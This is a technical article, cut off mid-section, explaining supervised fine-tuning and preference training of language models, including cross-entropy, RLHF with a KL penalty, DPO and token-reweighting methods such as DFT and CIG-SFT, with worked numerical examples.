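# Supervised fine-tuning of language models and the limits of cross-entropy for learning preferences

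## Instruction data, supervised fine-tuning and preference training

In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), a developer takes a language model that has already learned from a very large body of text and trains it further on prompts paired with written answers, until it produces answers of that kind. Preference training usually comes next. It uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, with a label marking the better answer in each pair.

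Lambert (2025), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, recalls that after the release of ChatGPT many companies doubted that they needed preference training, and that "instruction tuning is enough for alignment" was a common phrase. Instruction tuning is another name for SFT on instructions and answers. Lambert thinks the evidence against this claim is obvious. Whether he is right depends on what SFT can and cannot teach.

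### From continuing text to answering

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. Given a sequence of tokens, the model computes a probability for each token in the vocabulary as the next one. To generate text, a program draws a token from this distribution, adds it to the sequence and repeats the step. Pretraining adjusts the model's parameters so that the tokens that really do come next in the training text become more probable. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Human Preference Learning for Large Language Models*, write the quantity to maximise as

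$$\sum_{i=1}^{|x|} \log P(x_i \mid x_{<i})$$

where $x$ is a text of $|x|$ tokens, $x_i$ is its $i$-th token and $x_{<i}$ stands for everything before it.

Nothing in this sum rewards answering a question. If questions in the training text often appear in lists, another question is a good prediction. In Lambert's example, a pretrained model may continue the prompt "What is the capital of France?" by asking for the capitals of Germany and Italy. Fortune (2022) reported that GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, might well respond to a request to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old with more requests of the same sort. Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI, said in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022) that predicting the next word is "very different" from safely doing the task a user wants.

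A pretrained model may already have the knowledge to answer a question but still produce text that is unusable as a reply. Lambert gave Llama 3.1 405B Base, a pretrained model from Meta, the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It wrote "George W. Bush" and then continued with text about the governor of Florida, a deadline in gambling law and some calendar facts about 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which has been through SFT and preference training, gave Bush's name and the dates of his two terms, then stopped.

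### A demonstration and a preference pair

Suppose a developer wants better replies to the moon-landing request. The table shows, with invented texts, what each kind of training example would contain.

| | Demonstration | Preference pair |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Explain the moon landing to a six-year-old. | Explain the moon landing to a six-year-old. |
| Better response | "Some astronauts flew to the Moon in a big rocket. Two of them walked on it and picked up rocks. Then they all flew home." (the target) | "Some astronauts flew to the Moon in a big rocket. Two of them walked on it and picked up rocks. Then they all flew home." (chosen) |
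| Worse response | none | "Apollo 11's lunar module descended to the Sea of Tranquility on 20 July 1969." (rejected) |

The rejected response is accurate and fluent, but a six-year-old could not follow it. A preference pair can record that fault, which a training set of demonstrations has no way to do. However, the chosen response in a pair only has to be better than the rejected one, so both may be poor, whereas a demonstration is something a developer wants the model to write.

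Effort matters too, since people often find it easier to judge which of two responses is better than to write an expert one (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023, *Direct Preference Optimization*).

SFT uses the demonstration column. It minimises the same cross-entropy loss as pretraining, which is the negative log-probability that the model gives to the target tokens. Developers normally leave the prompt tokens out of the sum so that the model learns to write responses rather than users' questions. They also use a lower learning rate. Lambert cites OLMo 2, an open model whose peak learning rate was $3 \times 10^{-4}$ in pretraining and $1 \times 10^{-5}$ in SFT.

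Lambert describes SFT as an update per token and preference training as an update per response. This is a fair description of the practice, but it can mislead, because the log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so the SFT loss can equally be read as a loss on the whole response. Lambert also names a more fundamental difference, which is that preference losses are contrastive. They are computed by comparing two or more responses, while the SFT loss is computed on each response separately.

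### Where the instructions came from

Instruction tuning began with data that researchers already had. *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (Wei, Bosma and colleagues, 2021) used templates to turn more than 60 academic language datasets into instructions, then fine-tuned a 137-billion-parameter model, FLAN, on them. On types of task absent from this fine-tuning, FLAN beat the larger GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets, with no worked examples in the prompt for either model. A month later, *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization* (2021) introduced T0, which was trained similarly and often outperformed models many times its size. Academic tasks are narrow, however, and in 2022 OpenAI switched to demonstrations that hired labellers wrote for prompts from its customers. In OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), labellers preferred the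 outputs of the resulting InstructGPT models to those of FLAN and T0, and the company concluded that academic tasks do not fully represent how people use such models. InstructGPT had also gone through preference training, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the new demonstrations. Lambert writes that human-written sets of as few as 10,000 examples gave the best results soon after ChatGPT's release, but that large synthetic sets, whose responses come from other models, now work best on most tasks.

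### The usual order of training

Preference training of language models is older than FLAN. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) first fine-tuned a model on summaries of Reddit posts. It then collected people's judgements of which of two summaries of the same post was better, fitted a second model to those judgements, and trained the summariser to score well on that second model. InstructGPT applied the same order of pretraining, SFT and preference training to general instructions, and that order became standard.

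SFT comes first because annotators cannot usefully compare two outputs if the model does not answer the prompt. Newer recipes repeat stages or add reinforcement learning on problems with checkable solutions, but according to Lambert, models trained on preferences with reinforcement learning still start with SFT.

### The reward model and the Bradley-Terry formula

A preference label compares only two responses. To score responses that nobody has compared, developers train a reward model on these labels. It takes a prompt and a response and returns one number, the reward. Developers usually build it from the SFT model by adding a small layer that turns the network's final internal state into that number.

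The link between rewards and labels is the Bradley-Terry model, an old statistical model of paired comparisons. It treats each response as having a hidden strength and each human choice as a noisy reading of the two strengths. For a prompt $x$ with chosen response $y_w$ and rejected response $y_l$ (the letters stand for winner and loser), the probability that a judge prefers $y_w$ is

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_w)}}{e^{r(x,y_w)} + e^{r(x,y_l)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

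Here $r(x,y)$ is the reward of response $y$, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal rewards give a probability of 0.5, and a reward that is higher by 2 gives about 0.88.

The formula's predictions depend only on the difference between two responses' rewards. Adding 100 to the reward of every response to a prompt changes no prediction, so a reward has no meaning on its own. The formula also assumes that one number per response is enough to capture a judge's preferences, so it cannot represent a judge who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A.

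Training the reward model means minimising $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$ over the labelled pairs. If the reward model scores the chosen response 2 higher than the rejected one, the loss on that pair is about 0.13; if it scores the chosen response 2 lower, the loss is about 2.13. This loss is easy to confuse with the SFT loss because both are negative log-likelihoods, but the SFT loss uses the probability of a text, while the reward model's loss uses the probability of a judgement between two texts.

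### RLHF and the KL penalty

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more probable. Researchers call the language model in this role the policy and write it as $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, the probability of response $y$ to prompt $x$ given parameters $\theta$.

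A reward model is only an approximation, and it is least trustworthy on text unlike the text in its training pairs. Developers therefore hold the policy near a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, a frozen copy that is normally the SFT model. They measure the distance with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which for two distributions $p$ and $q$ over the same responses is

$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_y p(y) \log \frac{p(y)}{q(y)}$$

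The divergence is zero when the distributions are identical and positive otherwise. The order of the two distributions matters, so it is not a distance in the everyday sense. For example, suppose a prompt has two possible responses, and $p$ gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 while $q$ gives them 0.5 each. With natural logarithms, $\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q)$ is about 0.37 and $\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p)$ is about 0.51.

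The full RLHF objective, as Rafailov and colleagues write it in their account of the method, is

$$\max_{\pi_\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D},\, y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

The first term is the average reward over prompts from the dataset $\mathcal{D}$ and responses generated by the policy, where $\phi$ denotes the reward model's parameters. The second term is the penalty, scaled by $\beta$. A larger $\beta$ keeps the policy closer to the SFT model. Because the policy is the first argument of the KL divergence, the penalty is heaviest when the policy gives high probability to responses that are very unlikely under the SFT model. According to Rafailov and colleagues, the penalty keeps the policy where the reward model is accurate and stops it from collapsing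 onto a few high-reward answers.

### Direct preference optimisation

RLHF needs several models and repeated sampling during training. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, reaches for the same objective with neither a separate reward model nor reinforcement learning. Their starting point is that the best policy for the objective above has a known form:

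$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The best policy is the reference model with each response weighted up or down by its reward, and $Z(x)$ is whatever number makes the probabilities sum to one. Solving for the reward gives $r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$. Computing $Z(x)$ would mean summing over every possible response, which is hopeless in practice. But it depends on the prompt alone, and Bradley-Terry uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so it cancels. What remains is a loss on the policy itself:

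$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\Big(\beta\,\big[h(y_w) - h(y_l)\big]\Big), \qquad h(y) = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

This is the loss on one preference pair, with prompt $x$, chosen response $y_w$ and rejected response $y_l$. Training minimises its average over all pairs. The policy in training is $\pi_\theta$ and the frozen reference model is $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The fraction inside $h$ is the factor by which training has so far changed the probability of a response. Its logarithm, times $\beta$, takes the place of the reward, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function as before. The loss has no separate KL term; *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) notes that the constraint is implicit in the use of $\pi_{\text{ref}}$.

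Training normally starts with the policy equal to the reference model, so the fraction is 1 for both responses, $h$ is 0, and the loss on every pair is $\log 2$, or about 0.693. With $\beta$ at 0.1, if the policy later doubles the probability of a chosen response and halves that of its rejected partner, the loss on that pair falls to about 0.626. Each update pushes the chosen response's probability up and the rejected one's down, more strongly for pairs that the policy still ranks wrongly.

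When no SFT model is available for a preference dataset, Rafailov and colleagues make the reference model by running SFT on only the chosen response in each pair, maximising its likelihood.

### The claim under examination

*Aligning Large Language Models with Human* (Wang, Zhong and colleagues, July 2023), a survey from Huawei Noah's Ark Lab, says the main limitation of SFT is that it teaches a model only about the best responses and "cannot provide fine-grained comparisons to suboptimal ones". The survey adds that many preference-training methods reuse the SFT objective, or the parameters of the SFT model, to regularise and stabilise training.

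SFT treats every target response as correct, whether or not it is good, so calling the targets "best" describes what developers hope for. RLHF and DPO already reuse the SFT model's parameters, since they take that model as their starting point and reference. Developers can also reuse the SFT objective by adding a cross-entropy loss on good responses to the preference loss.

The survey also describes a way around this limitation. Chain of Hindsight (2023) puts a good and a bad response in the same training text, with words that mark which is which, and trains the model on it with an ordinary fine-tuning loss. The claim must therefore be limited to SFT on plain demonstrations, since a model can learn a comparison through cross-entropy when the comparison is written into the text.

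Read that way, the claim is still current. *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also describes SFT as imitation of expert demonstrations without an explicit reward signal.

Researchers can determine mathematically whether the loss on a demonstration contains any information about two other answers to the same prompt. But they have to measure how the likelihoods of better and worse responses change during SFT in a real network, because the same parameters produce every response and training on one affects the others. To test whether the missing comparisons make the finished model worse, they can run controlled experiments that train the same model with and without preference data. Similar experiments can test whether an added SFT loss makes preference training more stable. Developers' published recipes show which combinations they chose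 for models they meant to release, but are weaker evidence of cause, because developers change many things at once and seldom report what would have happened otherwise.

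## What the cross-entropy loss optimises

The full formula for the SFT loss shows what a model learns from demonstrations and why some researchers now want a different loss.

### From a response to a number

A language model gives probabilities to single tokens, so the first step is to build the probability of a whole response from them. For a prompt $x$ and a target response $y$ made of the tokens $y_1, \dots, y_T$, the chain rule of probability gives

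$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $y_{<t}$ stands for the target tokens before position $t$. This is exact. It doesn't assume that tokens are independent, because each factor depends on everything before it. The last token is normally a marker that ends the response, so the model also learns when to stop.

A product of hundreds of numbers below one is too small for a computer to handle well. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and putting a minus sign in front turns a quantity to maximise into a loss to minimise:

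$$-\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

The program that trains the model handles prompt and response as one sequence of tokens $s_1, \dots, s_n$. To leave the prompt out of the sum, developers use a mask $m_t$, which is 0 for the prompt's tokens and 1 for those of the response. Averaging over the dataset $\mathcal{D}$ gives the full objective:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{s \sim \mathcal{D}}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{n} m_t \log \pi_\theta(s_t \mid s_{<t})\Big]$$

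For example, suppose a target response has three tokens and the model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8. The response has a probability of 0.5 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.1. The three tokens contribute losses of 0.693, 1.386 and 0.223, which add up to 2.303, the negative logarithm of 0.1. The second token accounts for 60% of the loss. If training raised its probability to 0.5, the probability of the whole response would double and the loss would fall by 0.693.

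### The optimum is a copy of the demonstrations

Suppose many people answer the same prompt, and let $p_{\mathcal{D}}(y \mid x)$ be the share of them who give response $y$. Adding and subtracting $\log p_{\mathcal{D}}$ inside the expected loss splits it into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_{\mathcal{D}}}\big[-\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big] = H(p_{\mathcal{D}}) + \mathrm{KL}(p_{\mathcal{D}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta)$$

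$H(p_{\mathcal{D}})$ is the entropy of the demonstrations, which measures how much they vary, and training cannot change it. Training lowers the loss by reducing the other term, the KL divergence from the demonstrations to the model, which is zero only when the two distributions are identical. The model with the lowest possible loss therefore gives each response, including the weak ones, exactly as often as the demonstrators did.

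If 70% of the demonstrators give a clear explanation and 30% a muddled one, a model that copies these proportions has an expected loss of 0.611. A model that gives the clear explanation 90% of the time would be more useful, but its expected loss is 0.765, so training would move it back towards 70%. This is why developers spend so much effort on filtering demonstrations before SFT.

Real datasets usually have one demonstration per prompt, so the loss is smallest when the model gives each demonstration a probability of 1, which means memorising the dataset. Developers normally stop training well before that point. Because the model uses the same parameters for all prompts, it learns how common each kind of response is across similar prompts. If 30% of the worked solutions in a dataset skip steps, the model will tend to skip steps about that often on new problems.

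Statisticians usually want a loss that rewards a model for faithfully copying the proportions in its data. *Beyond Log Likelihood* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) lists the classical arguments for log-likelihood, including one from forecasting theory. Among scoring rules that depend only on the probability given to what happened, the logarithm is the only one under which a forecaster always does best by reporting honest probabilities. That is a strong reason to use it for weather forecasts, but the benefit is less obvious for an assistant, because nobody wants it to reproduce the share of muddled answers in its training data.

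### Reward-based training reverses the divergence

The best policy for RLHF, $\pi^*$, is the reference model reweighted by reward. Substituting it into the RLHF objective gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \beta \log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

Since $Z(x)$ does not depend on the policy, RLHF minimises $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi^*)$. The model is the first argument of this divergence, whereas in SFT it is the second.

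Suppose $\pi^*$ splits its probability evenly between two good answers, A and B, and the model always gives A. The reverse divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi^*)$, is only 0.693, because everything the model writes is likely under $\pi^*$. The forward divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi^* \,\|\, \pi_\theta)$, is infinite, because the model gives no probability to B. SFT therefore tends to spread the model's probability over every kind of demonstration, while reward-based training allows it to concentrate on a few high-reward answers.

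The two objectives differ in their targets as well as in the order of the arguments. If a network could match a given target exactly, either order would lead to the same optimum. But the SFT target is the mixture of responses the demonstrators produced, while $\pi^*$ assigns less probability to responses with low rewards. Training towards $\pi^*$ therefore requires a reward for any response the model might generate, which a dataset of demonstrations does not include.

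### The gradient on the logits

Before a language model produces probabilities, it computes one unrestricted number for each token $i$ in the vocabulary, called a logit and written $z_i$. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

If $y$ is the target token, the loss at this position is $-\log p_y = -z_y + \log \sum_j e^{z_j}$. Differentiating with respect to each logit gives

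$$\frac{\partial(-\log p_y)}{\partial z_i} = \begin{cases} p_y - 1 & \text{for the target token} \\ p_i & \text{for every other token} \end{cases}$$

At the second position of the example above, the target has a probability of 0.25, so the gradient on its logit is −0.75. If another token has a probability of 0.6, the gradient on its logit is 0.6, and the remaining tokens' gradients add up to 0.15, which brings the total to zero. Gradient descent moves against the gradient, so the target's logit rises and every other logit falls in proportion to its token's probability, whether that token would have led to a good answer or a bad one.

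The gradient of the loss with respect to the target's logit has magnitude $1 - p_y$, so it never exceeds 1. It is largest when the model assigns the target token a low probability and shrinks as that probability rises.

### Training on one prefix and generating from another

During SFT, the model predicts the fortieth token of a response from the first 39 tokens of the demonstration, which is called teacher forcing. When the finished model answers a user, it predicts the fortieth token from 39 tokens it generated itself. If it made an arithmetic mistake at token 20, it is now continuing a kind of text that the demonstrations rarely include, because their writers seldom made a mistake and then recovered from it.

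Behaviour cloning, in which a robot or a driving program learns by copying an expert's actions, has the same problem. A car that drifts slightly towards the kerb has a view of the road that the expert never had, so it steers worse and drifts further. Jiang and colleagues, in their 2026 comparison of SFT with reinforcement learning, treat SFT as closely related to behaviour cloning and write that errors compound in this way in both.

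In the worst case, a model that makes one mistake errs at every later token. Suppose the probability of an error is 0.001 at each token until the first mistake. In a response of 100 tokens, the model then makes about 4.9 errors on average, compared with 0.1 if mistakes had no effect on later tokens. For small error rates, the worst-case average grows roughly with the square of the response's length. Errors usually accumulate more slowly in practice, since many departures from a demonstration are harmless and pretraining includes plenty of text unlike any demonstration. In a long calculation, however, one wrong number can make every later step wrong.

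One remedy is to train the model on its own text. In on-policy distillation, the weaker model samples responses and a stronger model supplies the training signal on them. Reinforcement learning also trains on the model's own responses. Woodward, Gao and colleagues (2026) found in *Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory* that it generalised better than SFT, and this may be partly why. But Gu, Niu and colleagues (2026) note in *What Should SFT Learn?* that a model that learns only from its own text may never produce a strategy that a demonstration would have shown it.

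### Averaging by token or by response

Papers define the SFT loss in similar-looking ways that are not always equivalent. *RASFT* (Miao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) sums the token losses in each response and then averages over responses. Gu and colleagues divide the total loss by the number of unmasked tokens. Within a single batch, both formulas weight every token equally, so a long response has more influence than a short one.

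A developer can also average the loss within each response first and then across responses, which gives each response the same weight. If one response has 10 tokens and another has 190, weighting all tokens equally gives the long response 95% of the total weight. Averaging within each response first gives each response half, so a token in the short response counts 19 times as much as a token in the long one.

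This can change the optimum. Suppose half of the demonstrations for a prompt are the 10-token answer, half are the 190-token answer, and the two differ from the first token onwards. The best model gives each answer half the time if every token has equal weight, but produces the short answer's first token 95% of the time if every response has equal weight. Only the plain sum over tokens corresponds exactly to the KL divergence between whole responses.

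### Giving less weight to unlikely tokens

The classical arguments for log-likelihood assume that training starts from scratch. Li and colleagues object that SFT starts from a model that has already learned a great deal, and that its demonstrations may run to thousands of tokens, many of them arbitrary. For example, a solution may begin with "Let" where the model might have written "Suppose". Log-likelihood produces a large gradient on such tokens because the model gave them a low probability.

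To study the alternatives, they use a family of losses on the probability $p$ of each target token:

$$f_\alpha(p) = \frac{1 - p^\alpha}{\alpha}$$

As $\alpha$ approaches 0, this loss becomes the usual $-\log p$, and at $\alpha = 1$ it is $1 - p$. Its gradient with respect to the target's logit has magnitude $p^\alpha(1-p)$, so a larger $\alpha$ gives less weight to unlikely target tokens.

| Probability of the target token | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
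|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push under $-\log p$ | 0.99 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Push under $1-p$ | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.16 |

Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of SFT*, arrived at nearly the same loss by a different route. They start by rewriting the SFT gradient as an average over responses that the model samples itself:

$$-\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y^* \mid x) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\frac{\mathbf{1}[y = y^*]}{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right]$$

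Here $y^*$ is the demonstration, and $\mathbf{1}[y = y^*]$ is 1 if the sampled response matches it exactly and 0 otherwise. The right-hand side has the form of a reinforcement learning update in which only an exact match earns a reward, and that reward is divided by the model's probability for the response. Wu and colleagues blame this division for unstable training and poor generalisation. Their method, Dynamic Fine-Tuning (DFT), cancels it by multiplying each token's loss by the token's probability:

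$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DFT}} = -\sum_{t} \mathrm{sg}(p_t) \log p_t$$

The stop-gradient operator $\mathrm{sg}$ makes the weight $p_t$ a constant during differentiation. The gradient of this loss is $-\nabla p_t$, the same as that of $1 - p_t$, so DFT is the $\alpha = 1$ member of the family above.

The explanation is less convincing than the method. Dividing the reward by a tiny probability is exactly offset by how rarely the model samples such a response, and the gradient on a logit never exceeds 1 in magnitude under ordinary SFT. Moreover, the derivation concerns the probability of the whole response, and when Wu and colleagues used that as the weight, a model's average score on maths tests was 15.8%, against 15.9% before any fine-tuning. Weighting each token separately brought it to 31.6%. The benefit therefore seems to come from the choice of which tokens to emphasise, which the reinforcement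 learning argument does not explain.

The gains on maths are large and other groups have reproduced them. With Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small model that Alibaba pretrained on mathematics, Wu and colleagues measured 18.0% after ordinary SFT and 31.6% after DFT. Miao and colleagues, with 10,000 training examples and a slightly different set of tests, measured 13.5% for SFT and 24.2% for DFT. Li and colleagues also showed that most of the gain does not depend on the exact formula. Keeping $-\log p$ but ignoring every target token with a probability below 0.2 worked about as well as $1 - p$.

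### When the unlikely tokens are the lesson

An unlikely token may be a quirk of the demonstrator's wording, or it may be what the model needs to learn. Li and colleagues tested this on tasks where pretrained models start with very different levels of knowledge. They roughly measured what a model already knows by the average probability it gave to the target tokens before SFT. The table shows scores in per cent for one model on each kind of task.

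| Task | Model | Average target probability before SFT | Score before SFT | Score with $-\log p$ | Score with $1-p$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths problems | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0.80 | 15.0 | 17.0 | 32.8 |
| Medical questions | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.53 | 21.9 | 47.2 | 45.9 |
| Reading words drawn in keyboard characters | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.07 | 0.0 | 35.2 | 0.0 |

Training with the $1-p$ loss did not improve exact-match accuracy on the puzzles, because the loss has a small gradient when the target token is unlikely. At a probability of 0.01, the gradient of $-\log p$ with respect to the token's logit is 100 times as large as that of $1-p$. Log-likelihood also performed better in seven languages with little training data, including Yoruba and Nepali. Wu and colleagues report a similar failure of DFT on factual questions from the Natural Questions dataset, where ordinary SFT raised accuracy from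 31.2% to 36.6% and DFT lowered it to 30.1%.

Li and colleagues conclude that the right loss depends on the model's capability in the domain. However, their three tasks differ in answer length and in how noisy the demonstrations are, so they compared models of different sizes on one set of general instructions. An automatic judge preferred the $1-p$ version in 41.0% of comparisons at 3 billion parameters, 49.6% at 7 billion and 57.5% at 14 billion. This fits their account, but size was not the only difference between the models, because they also lowered the learning rate from $5 \times 10^{-5}$ for the smallest to $1 \times 10^{-6}$ for the largest.

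Noise in the demonstrations may matter as much as the model's capability. On a multiple-choice science test, a 14-billion-parameter model trained on clean labels scored 95.0% with $-\log p$ and 93.4% with $1-p$. After Li and colleagues corrupted some of the training labels, the same model scored 27.0% with $-\log p$ and 91.6% with $1-p$ on the same test. They describe the corruption as small, so the fall to 27.0% is surprisingly steep, but it makes sense that $-\log p$ did worse, given what each loss trains the model to copy.

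Suppose that at some point in a response, 70% of demonstrators write one token and 30% write another. The $-\log p$ loss is smallest when the model copies those proportions. At $\alpha = 0.5$, the best model gives the majority's token a probability of about 0.84, and under $1-p$ it gives that token a probability of 1. A loss of this kind discards minority labels whether they are bad or excellent, because it rewards agreement with the majority, which is only a proxy for quality.

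The same sharpening may make a model more reliable on maths problems it can already sometimes solve, but slightly reduce the range of problems it can solve at all. Gu and colleagues sampled 16 answers to each problem and measured the average accuracy and the share of problems solved at least once. DFT raised the average accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 17.2% to 31.7%, but the share of problems solved at least once fell from 55.6% to 51.1%.

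### Weighting tokens by what the prompt contributes

Gu and colleagues argue that a token's probability is the wrong measure of how much a model can learn from it. A model may assign the word "is" a probability close to 1 simply because of the words just before it, and then there is little to learn from that token. Their method, CIG-SFT (CIG stands for conditional information gain), instead measures how much the prompt helps to predict each target token.

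Before training starts, they run a frozen copy of the model over each demonstration twice, once with the prompt and once with the prompt left empty. Let $p_0$ be the probability of a target token with the prompt present and $p_0^-$ its probability without it. The score for the token is

$$c_t = \frac{\log p_0 - \log p_0^-}{-\log p_0^-}$$

with values below 0 raised to 0 and values above 1 cut to 1. (The paper adds a tiny constant to the denominator so that it is never zero.) The score is the fraction of the surprise at seeing this token that the prompt removes.

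The score then has to become a weight. For each position, Gu and colleagues look for a distribution $q$ over the next token that gives a high probability to the target in proportion to $c_t$, but stays close to the current model's distribution $p_\theta$:

$$\max_q \; c_t\, q(y_t) - \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p_\theta)$$

The solution multiplies the target token's probability by $e^{c_t/\lambda}$ and rescales all the probabilities so that they add up to one. Training the model towards $q$ has the same gradient as ordinary SFT with this weight on the token's loss:

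$$w_t = \frac{p_t\,(e^{c_t/\lambda} - 1)}{1 + p_t\,(e^{c_t/\lambda} - 1)}$$

where $p_t$ is the current model's probability for the target token. Gu and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.3.

Suppose a target token has a probability of 0.5 with the prompt and 0.05 without it. Its score is 0.77 and its weight at the start of training is 0.86. A routine word with a probability of 0.95 in both cases has a score of 0 and therefore a weight of 0, whereas DFT would give it a weight of 0.95.

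The table gives the results of Gu and colleagues on six maths benchmarks, in per cent, for the 1.5-billion and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-Math.

| Training | 1.5B: average accuracy | 1.5B: solved at least once in 16 | 7B: average accuracy | 7B: solved at least once in 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 16.5 | 51.6 | 17.2 | 55.6 |
| SFT | 13.8 | 42.3 | 19.7 | 49.4 |
| DFT | 26.3 | 49.0 | 31.7 | 51.1 |
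| CIG-SFT | 31.5 | 58.6 | 38.5 | 63.5 |

CIG-SFT did best on every measure and, unlike DFT, also increased the share of problems that the models could solve at all. (Elsewhere, the paper reports this share as 56.7% for the smaller model, still above the starting point.) When Gu and colleagues removed the score $c_t$, the smaller model's average accuracy dropped to 21.9%, so the score contributes. Over five training runs with different seeds, CIG-SFT averaged 31.0%.

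But a method can get much of the gain over ordinary SFT without comparing predictions with and without the prompt. PriFT, another method from 2026, sets its weights from the frozen model's probabilities with the prompt always present, and one version averaged 29.5% over the same five seeds. The differences are even smaller on code, where a 3-billion-parameter coding model scored 32.8% after SFT, 34.2% after DFT and 35.4% after CIG-SFT.

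The formula also suggests that CIG-SFT might fail on tokens that remain improbable even with the prompt. If a token has a probability of 0.01 with the prompt and 0.001 without it, the prompt makes it ten times more likely, yet its weight is only 0.02, because $w_t$ still contains the current model's probability. Ordinary SFT would give the token a weight of 1. Training data that is new to the model will contain many such tokens, as Li and colleagues' puzzles did. Gu and colleagues tested CIG-SFT only on maths and code, and only with Qwen2.5 models that Alibaba had specialised for those subjects, so we cannot tell from their results whether it has the same weakness as DFT.

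Giving unlikely tokens less weight is worth trying when a model already does well in a domain and the demonstrations are long or noisy. Plain log-likelihood is safer for teaching new facts, a new format or a language that the model barely knows. Nearly all of this evidence comes from open models released in 2024 with at most 32 billion parameters, and larger models may behave differently.

### Reweighting adds no comparison between responses

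DFT and CIG-SFT change how strongly the model learns each token of a demonstration, using weights computed from the probabilities that a model gives to those tokens. Neither method compares the demonstration with another response to the same prompt, so neither supplies a preference pair's judgement of which response is better. If the demonstration explains the moon landing to a six-year-old in simple words, a higher weight on "rocket" does not indicate that an answer about the Sea of Tranquility would be worse.

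That kind of information has to come from something beyond the demonstrations. In RASFT, the method of Miao and colleagues, the model also writes its own solutions during training, and a program checks their final answers. Correct solutions become extra targets. The share that are correct determines the weight of the expert's demonstration, which is higher for problems the model usually fails. With RASFT, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B reached an average maths score of 27.7%, compared with 25.1% for a version of the method without the model's own solutions. The new information comes from the checking program, which can check problems with a definite answer but cannot judge an explanation for a six-year-old. RASFT uses the incorrect solutions only to estimate how hard a problem is, and its loss never directly lowers their probability.

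## Why demonstrations carry no ranking of the alternatives

Reweighting a demonstration's tokens leaves all the other possible answers unranked, and collecting more demonstrations of the same quality does not help much either. The main reason is a problem of identification, the question of whether unlimited data of a given kind would determine what a learner is meant to learn.

### Two judges and one set of demonstrations

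Take the request to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old again, with three possible answers and two judges who score them differently.

| Answer | Reward from the first judge | Reward from the second judge |
|---|---|---|
| A simple, true story about astronauts in a rocket | 3 | 3 |
| An accurate sentence about the lunar module and the Sea of Tranquility | 2 | 0 |
| A simple but false story in which the astronauts meet people on the Moon | 0 | 2 |

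The first judge cares most about truth and the second about whether a child can follow. Both rank the rocket story first, so an expert who always writes the best answer will write it for either of them. Even a million demonstrations would all be the same story, and nobody could tell from them which judge the expert had in mind.

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) treats a source of data as a function $f$ that takes a reward function $R$ and returns the data that $R$ would produce in unlimited quantity. If $f(R_1) = f(R_2)$, no amount of data from that source can distinguish $R_1$ from $R_2$. The data are still good enough for a purpose $g$ if all the reward functions that fit them give the same result for $g$.

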